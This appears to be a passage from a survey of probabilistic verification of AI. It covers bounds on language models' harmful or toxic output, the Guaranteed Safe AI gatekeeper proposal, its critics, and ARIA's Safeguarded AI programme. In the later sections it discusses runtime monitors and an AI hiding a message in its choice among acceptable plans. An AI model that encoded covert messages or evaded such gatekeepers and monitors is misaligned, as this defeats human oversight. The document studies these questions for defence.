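The chains can also guide the choice of decoder. Raising the temperature setting makes the token probabilities more even, and lowering it makes them more concentrated. At a temperature of 0.5, drawing ten plans from the 1% version and keeping one that passes the ordering check gives a correctly ordered plan for practically every input. But even a perfect way of choosing among the ten would give the correct plan for only 56% of inputs, compared with 47% for greedy decoding.

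*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) found that the same kind of hidden difference can exist between chatbots. Models with identical refusals varied widely in how much probability remained on harmful answers.

### Molecules

For their other case study, Spieker and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 model, with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, that writes molecules in a text notation called SMILES. They gave it 200 short beginnings, such as one or two atoms. They used RDKit, a chemistry program, to test whether each complete string described a possible molecule, for instance whether every atom had an allowed number of bonds. The chains had 13,150 states on average. Building one took about eight minutes on a laptop, and checking it took 43 seconds.

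For 110 of the 200 beginnings, the chain contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, the average probability was 24.8% for complete strings and 8.4% for valid molecules, so about two thirds of the probability of complete strings went to invalid molecules.

The invalid share of two thirds applies only to the complete strings in the chain. Roughly three quarters of the probability never reached a complete string, so the average probability of a valid molecule for those 90 beginnings could be anything from 8.4% to 83.6%. The complete strings are also an unusual sample, because the analysis drops any text with a probability below 1 in 10,000, and a good generator should produce a great variety of molecules, each with a tiny probability. Drawing a few hundred strings from the model and checking them with RDKit would give a better estimate of how often it writes valid molecules.

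### Larger models and longer texts

With a fixed threshold, a checker spends as much effort on an unlikely branch as on a likely one. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe a tool of the same name that instead always extends the most probable unfinished text. They prove that no other order can deal with all texts above a given probability in fewer runs of the language model. This is because the beginning of a text is at least as probable as the whole text, so BEAVER never has to extend an improbable text to reach a more probable one.

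BEAVER gives a lower and an upper bound, and counts everything it has dropped towards the upper one. Wadhwa and colleagues applied it to five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models wrote up to 32 tokens in response to each of 300 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic answer were 2.2% and 23.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, and 68.4% and 90.8% for Qwen3-4B. Each prompt took about two minutes.

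These bounds clearly separate the two models, but a gap of more than 20 percentage points is far too wide to rule out rare failures. When at least 90% of answers had to be non-toxic, Qwen3-4B passed on 142 prompts and failed on 54, and the other 104 were undecided.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many failures as a method based on sampling. But that method counts only the probability of each text it samples, so an improbable text adds little. Ordinary statistical model checking would do much better. BEAVER's budget of 2,500 runs of the model is enough to generate at least 78 complete answers. If 90% of all answers were non-toxic, a sample of 78 would contain fewer than 60 non-toxic answers less than once in a thousand tests. For a model that does as poorly as Llama-3.3-70B on most of these prompts, a small sample would therefore establish failure with high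 confidence, though not with certainty.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful texts and add up their probabilities. This gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful text, so it can prove a model unsafe but never safe. As with COOL-MC, the number of states doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the main obstacle is the length of the text. LLMChecker needed 255,085 states for five tokens from Mistral-7B. At the same rate of growth, 20 tokens would need about 4 × 10²¹ states.

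Longer texts are manageable when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. Cooper and colleagues searched for 50-token continuations that models had memorised from their training data and could reproduce almost word for word. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation with probability 14.3%, and adding two near-copies raises the total to 35.8%. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 samples. The search works because a memorised passage is far more probable than any ordinary text of the same length.

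Fifty tokens is about two or three sentences. The frontier systems of 2026 often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and as agents they can work for hours. If a program kept 99% of the probability at each of 1,000 steps, it might be left with 0.004% of the total. To lose less than 1%, it would have to keep 99.999% at every step, and the number of texts would be astronomical. An agent also reads web pages and the output of other programs, and the language model does not supply probabilities for these.

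BEAVER also needs the model's complete token probabilities, which companies generally don't provide for their leading models. The companies could run such tools themselves, as Wadhwa and colleagues suggest, but outsiders can use them only on models with published weights.

One compromise is to sample the model's long reasoning and analyse only the short final answer. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten programming prompts from two reasoning models, then used BEAVER to bound the probability that the final code after each chain would fail a security check. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the check, BEAVER still proved in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other that the final code would fail it more than 10% of the time.

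### Who supplies the labels

In all these studies, another program labels texts as violations. The probability computed from the chain is therefore the probability that a text gets this label, which may differ from the probability that it is actually a violation.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier recognises 90% of harmful answers but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 0.09% + 1.00%, or about 1.1%, of all answers. A model checker that analysed every possible text would compute this rate exactly, but the rate is about eleven times the true rate of harmful answers. Improving the chain cannot correct this error. If the classifier instead missed a whole category of harm, the checker could return 0 for a model that regularly causes that kind of harm.

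Unfinished texts cause additional errors. If a model writes "hardly" as the tokens "hard" and "ly", it produces "The exam was hard" before it reaches "The exam was hardly a challenge". The property F mood ≤ −30 is already true at that point, whatever comes next. BEAVER can avoid this by labelling only complete answers, but in the toxicity test Wadhwa and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if the classifier flagged any prefix of it.

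Rules are more predictable than classifiers but cover less. The ordering rule for manufacturing plans is unambiguous, but a plan can satisfy it and still require a machine the factory doesn't have. RDKit can detect impossible molecules, but it wasn't used to check whether possible ones are poisonous. The label for memorised passages is the clearest, since it is based on counting the tokens in which two texts differ.

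Wadhwa and colleagues reply that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, and that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same classifiers and rules. This is a fair defence of their tool when it is compared with benchmarks, but it also means that "sound" and "exact" in these papers describe only the calculation. Someone still has to test the classifier against human judgement, preferably on the improbable texts that such a search finds.

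## The proposal to check AI systems against a probabilistic world model

A text that a classifier labels harmless may still do damage when someone acts on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) therefore propose verifying the effects of a system's output on the world. They argue that testing alone can't rule out serious failures in advanced AI, and that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to demonstrate that those systems are safe. The position paper has 17 authors, including Seshia, Russell, Tegmark and Abate, whose other work appears in earlier sections.

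### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model, ideally with a certificate that others can check. The guarantee may be either a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper bound on its probability.

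Dalrymple and colleagues suggest PCTL as one language for specifications. A requirement might be P≤0.000001 [ F≤1000 harm ], where "harm" is a label on states of the world model. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to do more. "Clean up as much dirt as possible" would not meet this requirement.

The proposal ranks verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. Interval iteration, the induction rule for preexpectations and supermartingale certificates can all provide such a bound for models small enough to handle. Statistical model checking does not reach level 9 because its interval may not contain the true probability.

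The world model could be an MDP in PRISM's language or a probabilistic program, which a refinement calculus can analyse. A "gatekeeper" would check each proposed plan or controller and let it take effect only if it came with a valid proof.

This arrangement partly addresses an objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argued that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools. The gatekeeper does not have to analyse the language model that wrote a plan. But if the proposed controller is itself a neural network, the proof has to cover it, so that network must be small enough to verify.

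### People as free choices

Many world models must include people, whose behaviour nobody can predict with exact probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the verifier to check all of them. This is free choice in pGCL. In McIver and Morgan's terms, the guarantee carries over to the real world if the real world refines the model, so the model has to allow everything people might do, which no proof assistant can check.

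Suppose a delivery robot passes a person in a corridor. They collide with probability 1% if the person stands still and 20% if the person steps out. If the model allows either behaviour, the upper bound on the collision probability is 20%. If it assumes that people step out at most 10% of the time, the bound is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 2.9%.

The 20% bound holds however often people step out, but it may rule out every useful robot, as worst-case assumptions did for cars in rush-hour traffic. The 2.9% bound is more useful but requires evidence for the 10% limit, and that evidence may go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

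The paper also gives a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000.

The formula is correct, but someone has to estimate ε, and the estimate must hold in the states this policy visits. A policy trained against the model may favour the states where the model is too optimistic.

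### Sound bounds can be too loose

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. The obstacle is state explosion. Dividing each of 20 continuous variables into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ regions.

He nevertheless maintains that a verifier can compute a sound bound in finite time for a model with uncountably many states. This is correct in principle, because a verifier can solve an interval MDP over finitely many regions, as Bacci and Parker did for small systems. Making the bound tight enough to be useful is harder, since Bacci and Parker's bounds varied widely with the settings.

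If the bound is too loose, the gatekeeper rejects the policy. Dalrymple regards this as a disappointment rather than a disaster, which is true as long as the organisation accepts the rejection, but people have a reason to bypass a gatekeeper that rejects almost everything.

Dalrymple expects that AI will have to guide the search for proofs. These proofs could combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one enormous grid. He also wants world models that people can build and analyse in parts. If the 20 variables formed ten independent pairs, ten grids of 100 regions each would be enough, for a total of 1,000 regions. In most real systems the parts interact, so a proof also needs guarantees about what passes between them. Dalrymple considers a framework for such models the hard part of the problem and the part to work on first.

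### Can anyone model a virus?

Andrew Dickson doubts that adequate models are possible for the threats that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he compares the proposal with engineers' use of a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their guarantee covered the program but not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

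Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects would be to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be conservative without being precise. She suggests ruling out infection by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

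Ammann's calculation is far smaller than a simulation of the whole body, though she accepts that her broader plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities. The calculation covers only harm that involves a virus, but the example specification in the 2024 paper includes toxic chemicals.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, offered a different defence in the discussion below Ammann's reply. He said that his earlier proposal with Tegmark was for DNA synthesis machines that make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, and that they had not proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. But the 2024 paper does describe an AI agent that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence is below a set bound, so the idea the critics objected to is in the paper. Checking a list is much easier and requires no probabilities, but it leaves the judgement about each new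 sequence to the board.

### Defining harm

Dickson gives misinformation as an example of a harm that is hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. A developer also cannot know in advance who will read a chatbot's answer, and so cannot know whose mind the world model should include.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute can fail once a system optimises for it. One of their options is to use a neural network to classify states as harmful. But the verifier would then bound the probability that the network applies the label "harmful", rather than the probability of harm itself. The language-model studies have the same weakness.

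Ammann prefers to specify which states a particular system may enter. For a power grid, engineers could require the frequency to stay between two limits. This gives a reach-avoid problem like the one with the robot and the stairs. She expects the approach to suit electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also doesn't expect it to suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

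Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general to show that it is needed. Ammann answered that many narrow applications could together protect critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage a hostile AI or person could do. This is a reasonable case for the research, but a much smaller claim than a general guarantee of safe AI.

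### What the model leaves out

A proof covers only the routes to failure that the model contains. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dickson adds that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a published proof is about the system answering them. Ammann suggests linking the proof to the system with cryptographic authentication and using tamper-resistant hardware.

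An AI system could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 plans all meet the specification, the choice of one can carry ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But many engineering problems have several good solutions, so the specification would have to single one out.

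The main protection against a wrong model is a runtime monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions. If they diverge, it switches control to a simpler backup system. Hatfield-Dodds objected that monitoring would be pointless if one really believed in the guarantee. The objection is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests whether the model still holds.

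Ammann describes a design in which the verifier has to look only a few steps ahead. Suppose a backup controller can always stop a robot within one metre. Before each move, the system checks whether the next two moves could bring the robot within a metre of the stairs. If so, the backup takes over. The proof needs only a model of two moves and of the backup, however complicated the main controller is.

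Small risks still add up over many short periods. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a danger and the robot makes ten moves a second, the bound on the risk reaches 3.6% after an hour. The design also requires a safe state to return to, which a robot may reach by stopping but a laboratory cannot reach once it has released a virus.

### Models written by AI

Advocates expect AI to do much of the work. Dickson agrees that AI will probably help with proofs but doubts that it will soon solve the harder problems of modelling and specification.

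*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes using language models for this too. When an agent enters unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a PRISM program describing how they seem to work. A model checker such as Storm would check the program against a specification, and the language model would use the result to revise the program. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments with this loop.

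Storm can check whether the program satisfies the specification, but not whether the program describes the surroundings correctly. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that finds a shortcut it has rarely used. If the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there, its model may predict that the route is safe. The verifier would therefore have to mark the route as uncertified until the robot had collected more data.

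Proof assistants can check AI-written proofs, but no comparable tool exists for checking world models, so Ammann wants human experts to write the models with AI assistance and keep them open to audit.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system. Dalrymple was the founding director of its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million. The reading list in Dalrymple (2023), *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, included COOL-MC and the work of Žikelić and colleagues on reach-avoid certificates.

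The original plan, which Dalrymple (2024) set out in *Safeguarded AI*, had three parts:

- Tools would let experts write world models and specifications, and would check the proofs.
- A machine-learning team would adapt frontier models to help build world models, search for proofs of probabilistic bounds, and train controllers that were easy to verify. It would demonstrate a controller in simulation that had a verified bound and also outperformed uncertified ones.
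- Application teams would put a gatekeeper into real use, for example in balancing an electricity grid.

ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million for it to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway.

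ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, such as grids and supply chains, although its *Safeguarded AI* page (2026) says the first-round projects will run to completion. One of these projects has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them. Ammann is now the programme's director, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser.

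In the revised plan of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The tools are still meant to support probabilistic temporal logic and reach-avoid supermartingales, but the applications now start with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027.

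ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page describes a funding call, opened on 4 September 2026, for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will try to break each system. Hatfield-Dodds had called the wider agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. These attacks will at least provide a practical test.

These projects will test only part of the original idea. A program's code is available in full, and many security properties have yes-or-no answers, so the projects may need no probabilistic world model at all. Success would be good evidence that AI can help prove large programs correct, but much weaker evidence that anyone can put a trustworthy bound on the probability that an AI system running a power grid will cause harm.
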